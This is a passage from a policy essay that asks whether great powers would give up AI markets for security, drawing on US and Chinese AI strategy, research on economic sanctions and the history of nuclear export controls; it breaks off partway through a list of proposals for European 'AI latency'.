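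Washington can also fight the rules instead of leaving the market. The White House complains of "burdensome regulations" from international bodies and wants American diplomats to oppose them. Under its export offer, deals must meet American security requirements and buyers must join the alliance. This is closer to the policy Anton Leicht described, in which a great power trades access for allegiance, than to a simple pursuit of sales.

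Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as a tool of statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If it is mostly approving such deals, the 33 packages are weaker evidence that Washington values market share for strategic reasons, and they might show only that it wants to help American companies sell.

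### China's plans

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists from Stanford-hosted DigiChina, notes that this is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and calls on China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

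China's economic programme for AI is mainly about adoption. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that a draft of the plan made the AI Plus initiative a top national priority, aimed to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, and stressed safe and orderly development. A commentary in Caixin calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had developed seven of the 28 strongest language models that March.

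The military part is more ambitious. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan gives priority to the army's transition to "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for fighting with AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Together with the adoption target, this priority suggests that Beijing expects AI to make China stronger. But modernising an army over five years is a different aim from winning a race to one breakthrough, so the plan does not establish that Beijing thinks a lead in frontier models would let one state prevail over all others.

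### How far to trust official language

American officials have recently made their own vocabulary harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Politico wrote that the aim was to rebrand the technology while others were calling for restraint (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*). Some agencies were still using the old term in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

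November's rule on remote access uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for what are usually called AI chips. A reader who took the term literally might conclude that Washington believed machines had already surpassed people. Smaller differences in wording also call for caution. The White House promises "military benefits" to the country with the largest AI ecosystem, while the government's *AI Action Plan* web page has "security benefits" in an almost identical sentence.

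Orders with deadlines are better evidence than slogans of how much a government values advanced AI. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, officials know what to buy and their superiors can check whether they bought it. Promising "dominance" commits nobody to anything, so it is no evidence of what a government would sacrifice. Fearon describes threats with the same weakness, which a government loses nothing by making. Officials may also exaggerate a race to win money from Congress or to resist regulation.

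Governments may also say less than they believe. Hegseth's strategy has classified annexes, and a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would have good reason not to tell its rivals. The public documents are strong evidence that both governments value AI highly and expect military benefits from it, but much weaker evidence that they believe AI could let one state prevail over any other, as the argument's first premise requires. Hegseth's forecast of a race with no end in sight fits that belief poorly, because a decisive advantage would presumably end the race.

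### The case for a decisive advantage

The best-known public case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They start from the possibility that AI could take over AI research. Each generation would then help to build the next, and a lead of a few months might grow too large for a rival to close. The leader could accelerate all its military research at once, perhaps including research into ways to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent.

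"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival that saw a decisive AI lead coming would have strong reason to sabotage it, through cyberattacks or by bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and warns that an American crash programme would provoke such sabotage. If this is right, a government could believe that AI offers a decisive advantage and still accept limits on development, provided its rivals were under the same limits. A European rule that bound only American labs would not meet that condition.

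In the RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd (2025) treat a decisive weapon as one of several possible results of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot retaliate. They also consider a slower shift in the balance of power, in which AGI could change the contest between hiding and finding forces, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. They add that breakthroughs have rarely produced weapons with an immediate decisive effect, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than having it first. But they think governments must plan for such a weapon because nobody can rule it out.

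That reasoning matters for the first premise because a government can value a decisive advantage highly without thinking it likely. In the previous section's model, if a government saw only a 5 per cent chance that the prize exists, the expected value of a $50 trillion advantage would fall to $2.5 trillion, which is still half the figure in the original example.

### The case against

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods more widely. Japan later took the lead in parts of the electronics industry without overtaking the United States, which was better at putting computers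 to use. In both cases Ding credits much of the outcome to training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, separate progress in AI models from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and ways of working. On their account, a more capable model does not automatically give its owner more power.

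If Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, V could be very large while Δp stayed small. A six-month halt to training would barely reduce an advantage that depended on 20 years of adoption, so avoiding even a limit on development might not be worth losing a market. But Ding's theory only partly supports the American export policy, because customers who adopt American AI also become more productive, which helps the United States mainly when they are allies.

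The two sides disagree about whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Believers in a decisive lead can reply that AI agents might write the software, plan the reorganisation and design the weapons, whereas electric motors never redesigned a factory. Sceptics answer that agents would still have to wait for experiments, factories, permission and trust. Models have improved quickly since both sides wrote, but that does not settle the disagreement, because the sceptics' main claim is about what happens after a model exists. Hegseth's long list of internal obstacles suggests that the Pentagon has the problem the sceptics describe.

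### What military use has shown

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and it has since become a system for finding and choosing targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it. With Maven, about 20 people could match the targeting work that took a cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed years of exercises with software engineers to reach that point, so the case is evidence for Ding's view of adoption as much as for the value of AI.

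The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested Maven on a much larger scale. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the system, which Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

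The number of targets measures speed, but not how many were worth hitting or what the strikes achieved. Minab suggests that a faster process can lead forces to strike on bad information before anyone corrects it. Maven's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the aircraft, missiles and satellites that American and Israeli forces already had. At the end of September, seven months after the war began, a Political Wire headline reported that talks between the United States and Iran had yielded little.

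A decisive advantage would have to work against the strongest rival, which is China rather than Iran. China has nuclear weapons, frontier models only months behind the American ones and an army that is also adopting AI. Choosing targets faster would help in a war with China, but it would not by itself find submarines, stop nuclear missiles or replace munitions as forces used them up. The war in Iran did not test these abilities, which are closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind.

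## What studies of economic sanctions show when security is at stake

A government under sanctions has to give something up, which it doesn't have to do when it publishes a strategy paper. It can change its policy to recover its trade, or keep the policy and accept the loss. Researchers have compared hundreds of these choices, so sanctions are the best-measured example of economic pressure conflicting with a security interest.

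### Success rates by goal

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets, goals or phases, so the team scored 204 observations. They rated each from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a product of 9 or more a success. Sanctions therefore count as a success if they contributed modestly to a partly achieved goal (3 × 3), but not if they played a minor part in a fully achieved one (4 × 2).

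The table gives their results beside those of the 1990 edition, which Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reproduces.

| Goal | Successes (2007) | Rate (2007) | Rate (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | 33% |
| Changing or destabilising a government | 25 of 80 | 31% | 52% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | 33% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 of 29 | 31% | 20% |
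| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | 25% |
| All | 70 of 204 | 34% | 34% |

The 2007 figures seem to support the view that governments give up money sooner than security. Sanctions succeeded half the time when the demands were modest, but only 27 per cent of the time for the two military goals combined. In the 1990 edition, however, sanctions with modest demands did no better than average. The number of cases classed as modest fell from 51 to 43 between the editions while the dataset grew, so the team must have reclassified some of them. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons also counted as a modest goal in the 1990 edition, although few decisions matter more to a country's security.

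The military categories have a different problem, which is that they include attempts to weaken an enemy's armed forces, such as the blockades of both world wars, that could help win the war without persuading anyone to concede. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it.

How friendly the two sides were before the dispute made a larger difference. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between friendly countries and 19 per cent of cases between hostile ones. Hufbauer and colleagues explain that friends have more trade and goodwill to lose, and worry less that one concession will invite further demands. That is encouraging for the EU, because America is its ally. But the median country imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times the size of its target's, while the EU's economy is smaller than America's.

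### Pape's re-examination

Robert Pape, a political scientist, reviewed the 40 cases that the 1990 edition counted as successes. He accepted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five cases met all three conditions.

Of the other 35, Pape attributed 18 to military force, including foreign-backed coups. In eight, the target made no meaningful concession. Six were commercial disputes, and three were impossible to judge. After also removing unsuitable cases from the whole dataset, he put the success rate at 6 per cent.

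Three of the surviving successes were minor. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, El Salvador agreed to keep three convicted murderers in jail, and Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv. The other two involved security. South Korea cancelled a nuclear plant. Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China, agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border for 13 months. Landlocked Nepal lost an estimated 4.6 per cent of its national income. Even so, Pape thinks a domestic democracy movement mattered more than the sanctions.

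One of the rejected cases is unusually relevant because the United States was a target. In 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output to make the United States and the Netherlands abandon their support for Israel. The 1990 edition counted this as a success, but Pape calls it a failure because neither country changed its position and nearly all the producers lifted the embargo the following year.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the dataset, replied that the team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), in the same issue of the journal, defended his original findings. David Baldwin, another political scientist, considers whether the two sides of the debate are talking about different things. Pape wanted to know what sanctions can achieve on their own, so it made sense to exclude any case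 that force could explain. A regulator cannot use force, so Pape's stricter test is the better guide to what the EU could achieve by economic means alone. Most researchers are less pessimistic than Pape. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that some meaningful change occurs in about 40 per cent of cases.

Pape excludes commercial disputes from his count because, he argues, a government in such a dispute picks whichever option makes it richer. A government under sanctions already knows that conceding would make it richer, and has to decide whether its political aim is worth the loss. The weak version of the argument about AI rests on much the same distinction, between a copyright policy and a halt to training. Pape expects sanctions to work best on minor issues that do not affect the target's territory, security or wealth, or its government's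 hold on power.

The two studies also disagree about whether greater economic damage brings more concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, against 1.6 per cent for failures, excluding Iraq as an extreme case. Pape recoded the cases and found no significant relationship. Iraq lost 48 per cent of its income under the sanctions of the 1990s and still did not give in. Pape attributes such resistance to nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners.

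### Threats that work without sanctions

Both studies may underestimate economic pressure, because the most effective threats are hard to observe. Suppose 100 governments are considering a policy that the United States has promised to punish. Sixty depend heavily on American trade and drop the idea. The other 40, which are best able to resist, go ahead. The United States imposes sanctions on them, and four give in. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 10 per cent, although the threat and the sanctions together changed the behaviour of 64 governments.

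The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and others compiled, partly corrects for this. It covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, including threats that never led to sanctions, so researchers can check whether targets that were willing to concede did so at the threat stage, as bargaining models predict. A threat can also end without sanctions because the government that made it backed down, so the data record how each dispute ended.

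Many of the cases in this dataset are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude, so a high success rate across all of them would be weak evidence about disputes with military stakes. The dataset also omits governments that expected sanctions and so never did anything to provoke a threat. To detect those cases, a researcher has to compare countries that were vulnerable to sanctions with countries that were not, and see which pursued the policy that would draw sanctions.

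### Nuclear weapons and dependence on the United States

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, made that comparison for nuclear weapons and found the strongest evidence against the idea that security always outweighs economic pressure. He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and compiled a separate list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller finds that sanctions since then have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. The states that held back were those that depended most on the United States, both economically and for their security. Only isolated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, so the sanctions Washington actually imposed mostly failed.

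Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades, according to a profile of Miller from Brown University. Highsmith (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. Successful deterrence could explain this, but so could most American partners not wanting nuclear weapons.

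In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, the reviewers largely accept that the sanctions worked. Julia Macdonald points out that nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules in the same years, which makes the effect of American policy hard to isolate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also held back its own allies. He thinks each superpower could accept a general ban because the other was enforcing it too. If so, giving up the bomb was less dangerous for a country because its neighbours were also less likely to acquire one.

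### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme because it doubted American protection. Lind and Press (2025) trace President Park Chung-hee's decision to American troop withdrawals and the Nixon Doctrine, which made allies mainly responsible for their own defence. Park arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* quotes a June 1975 interview in which he told The Washington Post that his country would have to develop a bomb if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. The United States and Canada pressed him to drop the French plant, and he did. The 1990 dataset records no economic loss for South Korea, so the threat worked without sanctions. Pape counts the case as a success only because he had no firm evidence for another explanation.

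Taiwan's case is less clear. In August 1976 Washington announced that it would hold up a shipment of reactor fuel and the licences for two new reactors unless Taiwan stopped reprocessing. Taiwan dismantled one plant early the next year. According to Pape, it went on reprocessing in secret until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. A spy then exposed the work, and Taiwan closed the plant and surrendered the plutonium. Pape found no evidence of an economic threat in 1988, and suggests that Taiwan feared either a Chinese invasion or the loss of American protection. Miller is more favourable to sanctions, and concludes from the same case in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned.

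Washington did not get its way in either case by closing its market to ordinary goods. Its visible leverage over Taiwan came from supplying nuclear fuel, not from buying Taiwan's exports. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian reactors generally make a country more vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because sanctions can then damage its energy supply. The EU's nearest equivalent is ASML's control over chipmaking machines, not the EU's consumer market.

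American protection probably mattered more than either fuel or trade, though nobody can measure its share precisely, and Miller's own account combines economic and security dependence. South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb to protect themselves from neighbours, but building one could leave them less safe if it meant losing the protection the United States already gave them. In the terms of the earlier model, refusing the American demand carried a large strategic loss (δ), perhaps larger than the loss from complying (Δp). Economic pressure therefore did not have to outweigh security, because both countries also had security reasons to comply.

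Miller's findings show that a state will give up a potentially decisive weapon under pressure, but mostly when the pressure comes from a state that helps to defend it. The EU cannot offer the United States this kind of protection or threaten to withdraw it. Europe depends more on the United States for security, since American troops help to defend Europe.

### From governments to firms

Sanctions punish a state for its policy, while a market rule sets conditions for any company that wants to sell. A lab can publish a summary of its training data to keep its European customers without the American government publicly conceding anything. When a company's lawyers settle the matter, there is little to provoke the nationalism that Pape describes. For deployment rules, the record of sanctions therefore probably understates market leverage.

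That advantage disappears once the home government takes up the dispute. White House complaints about foreign technology rules have already turned some ordinary compliance questions into arguments between governments. A limit on development would almost certainly start another, and the EU would then have to influence a state that would lose very little. The $14 billion of yearly European sales in the earlier example is about 0.05 per cent of American national income. The oil embargo cost an estimated 0.4 per cent and still failed to change American policy.

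Pressure between allies can also damage the relationship. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) argues that when one liberal state coerces another, the target and other friendly states watching begin to hedge against the coercing state. The paper is about Washington and Seoul, but a European threat to exclude American labs could have the same effect, and Europe has fewer alternatives to American protection than America has to European customers.

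The selection problem applies to market rules too. A lab that designs its documentation to satisfy the EU avoids a dispute, so a count of open disputes would understate the EU's influence. But regulators may also never make demands they expect labs to refuse. The AI Act sets no cap on training, so no lab has yet had to choose between accepting such a cap and leaving the European market.

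## Nuclear technology: exports given up for security, and the limits of that choice

After 1945 the United States repeatedly gave up nuclear sales because it feared that foreign governments would use the technology to build bombs. Laws passed in 1946, 1954 and 1978 changed how much trade it was willing to lose. Their results test the argument's third premise, that a government will put its military position above a market.

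The main worries were enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also make bomb material. South Korea and Taiwan planned to obtain plutonium through reprocessing. A state that has reactors but neither process will struggle to make a bomb.

### Closing the trade and reopening it, 1946 to 1974

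The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain and Canada, which had helped the United States build the first bombs. Washington clearly put secrecy above its allies, but it gave up very little money, because no country had a nuclear power station in 1946 and a civilian market barely existed. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe (2019) describes how the policy broke down. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had the expertise to build reactors and few qualms about selling them. American officials concluded that they would have more influence over the trade if the United States also sold reactors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear help to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress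 rewrote the Act to allow exports. Buyers had to accept safeguards (checks that nobody was diverting material to weapons) and promise not to use American supplies for bombs or pass them on without permission.

These conditions were hard to enforce when several countries wanted the same customer. India told each supplier just enough about the others' offers to keep them all bidding. Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor in 1955, improving on an earlier French proposal. Canada then supplied a larger reactor, the United States provided heavy water for it, and an American firm helped design a reprocessing plant. India refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards and accepted only separate arrangements with each supplier. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium produced in the Canadian reactor and separated at the reprocessing plant.

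### The 1978 Act and Euratom's refusal

Congress responded with much stricter terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978). It promised reliable fuel supplies to countries that followed non-proliferation policies, but attached conditions. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes them. Under any new agreement, a country without nuclear weapons had to accept international safeguards on all its nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. It also needed American consent to reprocess any fuel it had used in an American reactor, even if the fuel came from elsewhere. The president had to seek the same terms from existing customers.

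Euratom, the nuclear arm of the European Community, was the most important of these. Its agreements with Washington, signed between 1958 and 1960, did not give the United States a general right of consent over reprocessing, and the new law banned exports to anyone who withheld that right. Congress gave Euratom one month to agree to renegotiate. On the last day, 10 April 1978, NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported that Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, was reasonably sure the Community could avoid an embargo but thought it might miss the deadline.

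Euratom then refused to renegotiate, and the United States stopped its nuclear exports. In July Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided that reprocessing stayed off the agenda until an international study of it had finished. Washington accepted and exports resumed. The study ended in February 1980 and found that non-proliferation alone was not a reason to defer reprocessing. A year later Euratom still had not begun anything it considered negotiations.

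Trade continued only because the president waived the ban each year. President Carter explained that to waive it, he had to find that ending cooperation would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the country's security. So the legal justification for selling to Europe was also about security. In the earlier model's terms, cutting off an ally could have a strategic cost (δ), and the law allowed for this.

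According to *Atomic rumblings*, an article on the later stages of the dispute, Euratom accused the United States of going back on a binding agreement and showed little enthusiasm even for an offer to approve reprocessing for up to 30 years. Other customers were also reluctant, and by January 1981 Washington had revised its agreements only with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), none of which it considered a serious proliferation risk. Seventeen countries and Euratom kept their old terms.

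Carter also limited development by American industry. In 1977 he indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and delayed the breeder reactor, which depends on it, hoping that other countries would do the same. GAO found that nine other countries had reprocessed their own fuel or were planning to, and that American restraint had done little to change their plans. Carter took little military risk, because the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. A government that halted frontier AI training alone might lose a lead it still needed.

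### How much trade the controls cost

American companies lost most of their share of reactor exports before the 1978 Act. The table groups GAO's yearly figures for sales to the non-communist world.

| Period | Reactors exported | From US companies | Average capacity sold per year | US share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 29 | 24 | 6,200 megawatts | 86% |
| 1974–77 | 34 | 16 | 8,600 megawatts | 45% |
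| 1978–80 | 12 | 4 | 3,300 megawatts | 39% |

If American companies had kept their 1970–73 market share, they would have sold roughly 15 more reactors in 1974–77. The further fall in their share after the Act lost them less than one reactor sale. Even that small loss may be due to chance, because a single large order in 1978–80 could move the share by about ten percentage points. The shrinking market reduced their sales far more than the change in share did.

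But the figures don't rule out the controls as a cause of lost American sales, because Washington had begun to restrict enrichment technology and demand control over reprocessing before Congress put those policies into law. Iran ordered six reactors from West Germany and France between 1975 and 1977, after refusing to give Washington a veto over reprocessing. Spain, however, chose German reactors in the same years because the financing was better. South Africa bought from France after General Electric's consortium with a European firm broke up. Argentina and Romania chose reactors that run on natural uranium, which American companies did not make, though the US Commerce Department thought Argentina wanted them partly to avoid depending on enriched fuel.

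Enrichment is a clearer case of limited capacity. The United States had a monopoly on enriching fuel for ordinary power reactors until 1975, but starting in 1974 it took no new orders for four years. Customers were already worried about relying on one supplier, and the 1973 oil embargo added to their concern. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed the enrichment company Urenco, while France and its partners built Eurodif. Several European countries also signed contracts with the Soviet Union.

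All of this started before the 1978 Act. Energy Department officials reported that some customers later gave the Act as a reason for ending American contracts. But by then the slowdown in nuclear power had left the world with too much enrichment capacity, and customers may have welcomed an excuse to leave. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants could meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the United States.

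GAO concluded that American companies were at some disadvantage but declined to estimate its size. Westinghouse's 1979 sale of two reactors to South Korea, worth about $1.4 billion in American exports, gives a rough upper limit on the loss in the two clearest cases, Iran and Brazil. At that price, Iran's six reactors and the two that Brazil ordered from West Germany would have brought in $5.6 billion over years of construction, about 0.2 per cent of America's national income in 1979. Washington was therefore willing to lose billions of dollars to keep control over bomb material. It sought the same control over its European allies for only a few months before exports resumed.

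### Why suppliers loosen their own rules

Brazil's 1975 deal with West Germany showed how little one country's restraint achieved. Brazil wanted a complete nuclear industry, but the United States would neither share enrichment technology nor guarantee future fuel supplies. West Germany sold Brazil at least two reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and let Brazilian firms take part in construction. Dependence on American protection had helped stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, but West Germany also depended on American troops and still sold one to Brazil.

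The United States and the Soviet Union responded by bringing the exporting countries together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany resisted until both superpowers put pressure on them. In January 1976 the members adopted common guidelines, which discouraged sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none and required inspections if such a sale went ahead. The bargain was probably easier to accept because it restricted a few dangerous sales and let suppliers keep competing for the bigger business of reactor orders under safeguards. France also wanted compensation before it would withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea.

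Gheorghe builds a general theory from this history. Sellers care most about market share, so when there are many of them, a buyer can play one off against another to get a lower price, better equipment and weaker safeguards. Great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel, but only if they trust one another enough to enforce the rules. Such a cartel is easiest to organise for a single dominant power and hardest for several powers in an intense rivalry.

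To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and sellers competed freely. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, after the cartel formed. From 1991 to 2014, only North Korea did, while South Africa gave its weapons up. The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years.

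In the late 1960s, Canada was so keen to sell reactors to Romania that a senior official of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania later set American and French suppliers against each other for "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. The guidelines had narrowed Romania's options, but suppliers still competed. In 1978, two years after the guidelines, a French firm won the order by offering a better price and less intrusive inspections.

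Other research supports the theory's first claim, that supply matters. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that sensitive nuclear help from abroad makes a country more likely to acquire the weapon. The commercial motive is more open to dispute, because Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) explains such help by the supplier's strategic position. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* adds that a country must also want the bomb, which requires a grave threat and no ally it can rely on for protection.

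The political scientist Bryan Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, questions whether the cartel deserves the credit. The number of treaties and rules against proliferation grew over the same decades, and suppliers learned from India's test what was unsafe to sell. Either could produce the same downward trend. The South Korean case is similarly ambiguous. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, the month the group adopted its guidelines, but the United States had already been pressing South Korea, France and Canada directly for months.

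India's return to the market in 2008 does not fit the theory easily. By then the United States had persuaded the group to require safeguards on all nuclear facilities of any buyer without a recognised right to nuclear weapons. In September 2008 the members exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. The United States was the only superpower, so on Gheorghe's account the cartel should have been at its strongest, yet the United States campaigned for the exemption. Reactor companies wanted Indian orders, but the American government also wanted India as a partner against China. Commercial and strategic motives both favoured the exemption, so the case cannot show which was stronger.

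Gheorghe forecast in 2019 that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China would weaken the rules again, and named Saudi Arabia as a likely beneficiary. If China offered easier terms, Washington would be tempted to match them. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, calling it a "multi-billion-dollar" partnership (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) criticises the agreement for leaving out the IAEA's stricter inspection rules and for opening a path to enrichment. An earlier American standard required buyers to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

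The agreement fits the forecast, though sales may not be the main reason for it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that President Trump has tied cooperation to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement itself contains no such condition. Enrichment would have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. AGSI expects the agreement to come into force in December 2026.

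### Leverage belonged mostly to the seller

In nearly all these disputes the United States was the seller, and it threatened to withhold something the buyer needed. It told South Korea that it would stop financing reactors and end all nuclear trade, and it cut off Euratom's supplies. With AI, by contrast, the EU is a buyer threatening to refuse a product. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of US leverage over Europe than of the reverse.

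Buyers had some power, and it grew as the number of sellers increased. Taiwan had bought its first six reactors from American companies, but in 1980 it invited international bids for the first time, for two more. Each bidder's government had to promise export licences and enough enrichment for the plant's 40-year life. South Korea insisted on the right to cancel its Westinghouse contracts if the licences came late. Congress later removed limits on enrichment supplies to countries that, like South Korea, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

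These buyers wanted a more dependable supply, and so did the seller's companies. None of the buyers made its orders depend on the United States slowing its own weapons programme. India criticised Washington for not limiting its arsenal but had no reactor order large enough to change that policy. The nuclear record therefore contains no direct test of a buyer demanding limits on weapons development, but it suggests that a customer can obtain conditions of sale when other suppliers are available. This supports the weak version of the argument about AI.

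The seller also lost leverage by using it. French officials warned that denying technology might push countries to develop their own, and Europe was already building enrichment plants. GAO noted that falling sales reduced America's ability to persuade others to accept stricter rules. If Washington restricted European access to AI often enough, it would give Europeans the same reason to find or build a substitute.

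### How far nuclear technology resembles AI

Four differences affect how much the nuclear precedent can say about AI.

| | Nuclear technology, 1946–80 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The US government owned the weapons and the enrichment plants; companies built reactors | Private labs own the leading American models |
| Civilian revenue | Paid little towards the weapons programme | Helps pay for the next model |
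| Suppliers | One main enricher until 1975; several reactor exporters | Several American labs, with Chinese developers months behind |
| Copying | Needs factories, rare materials and years of work | Takes hours once someone has a model's files |

State ownership made the early nuclear restrictions easy to impose. In 1946 no private exporter had an established business to lose, but a modern government has to order, pay or persuade an AI lab to leave a market. A lab that loses foreign customers may also have less to spend on research, whereas Westinghouse could lose a reactor order without delaying warhead production. Both differences make a government less likely to give up a market for AI than for reactors.

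Gheorghe's theory implies that competition between American and Chinese developers will weaken any attempt to ration AI, especially while their governments are rivals. This competition also gives Europe another supplier to turn to. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the Soviet Union's cooperation, and a similar cartel for AI would need China's.

AI suppliers have less control than nuclear suppliers over open-weight models, but more over closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas inspectors can count fuel rods. But when customers reach a closed model over the internet, its owner can cut off their access within minutes. A country that lost its nuclear supplier still had the reactor and whatever fuel was on site, so it had time to look for another supplier. European companies that lost access to a closed model would have nothing to use in the meantime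 unless they had prepared a replacement.

### "AI latency" for Europe

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* that Europe should be able to produce a "good enough" AI model in a crisis without competing at the frontier in normal times. They compare this to nuclear latency, where a state has no bomb but could build one fairly quickly. Their main example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium. Full independence would be far more expensive, with one estimate putting a European technology stack at $300 billion and ten years of work.

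The plan has five parts. Participating countries would:

1. run a permanent programme that adapts open-weight models and distils them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output;
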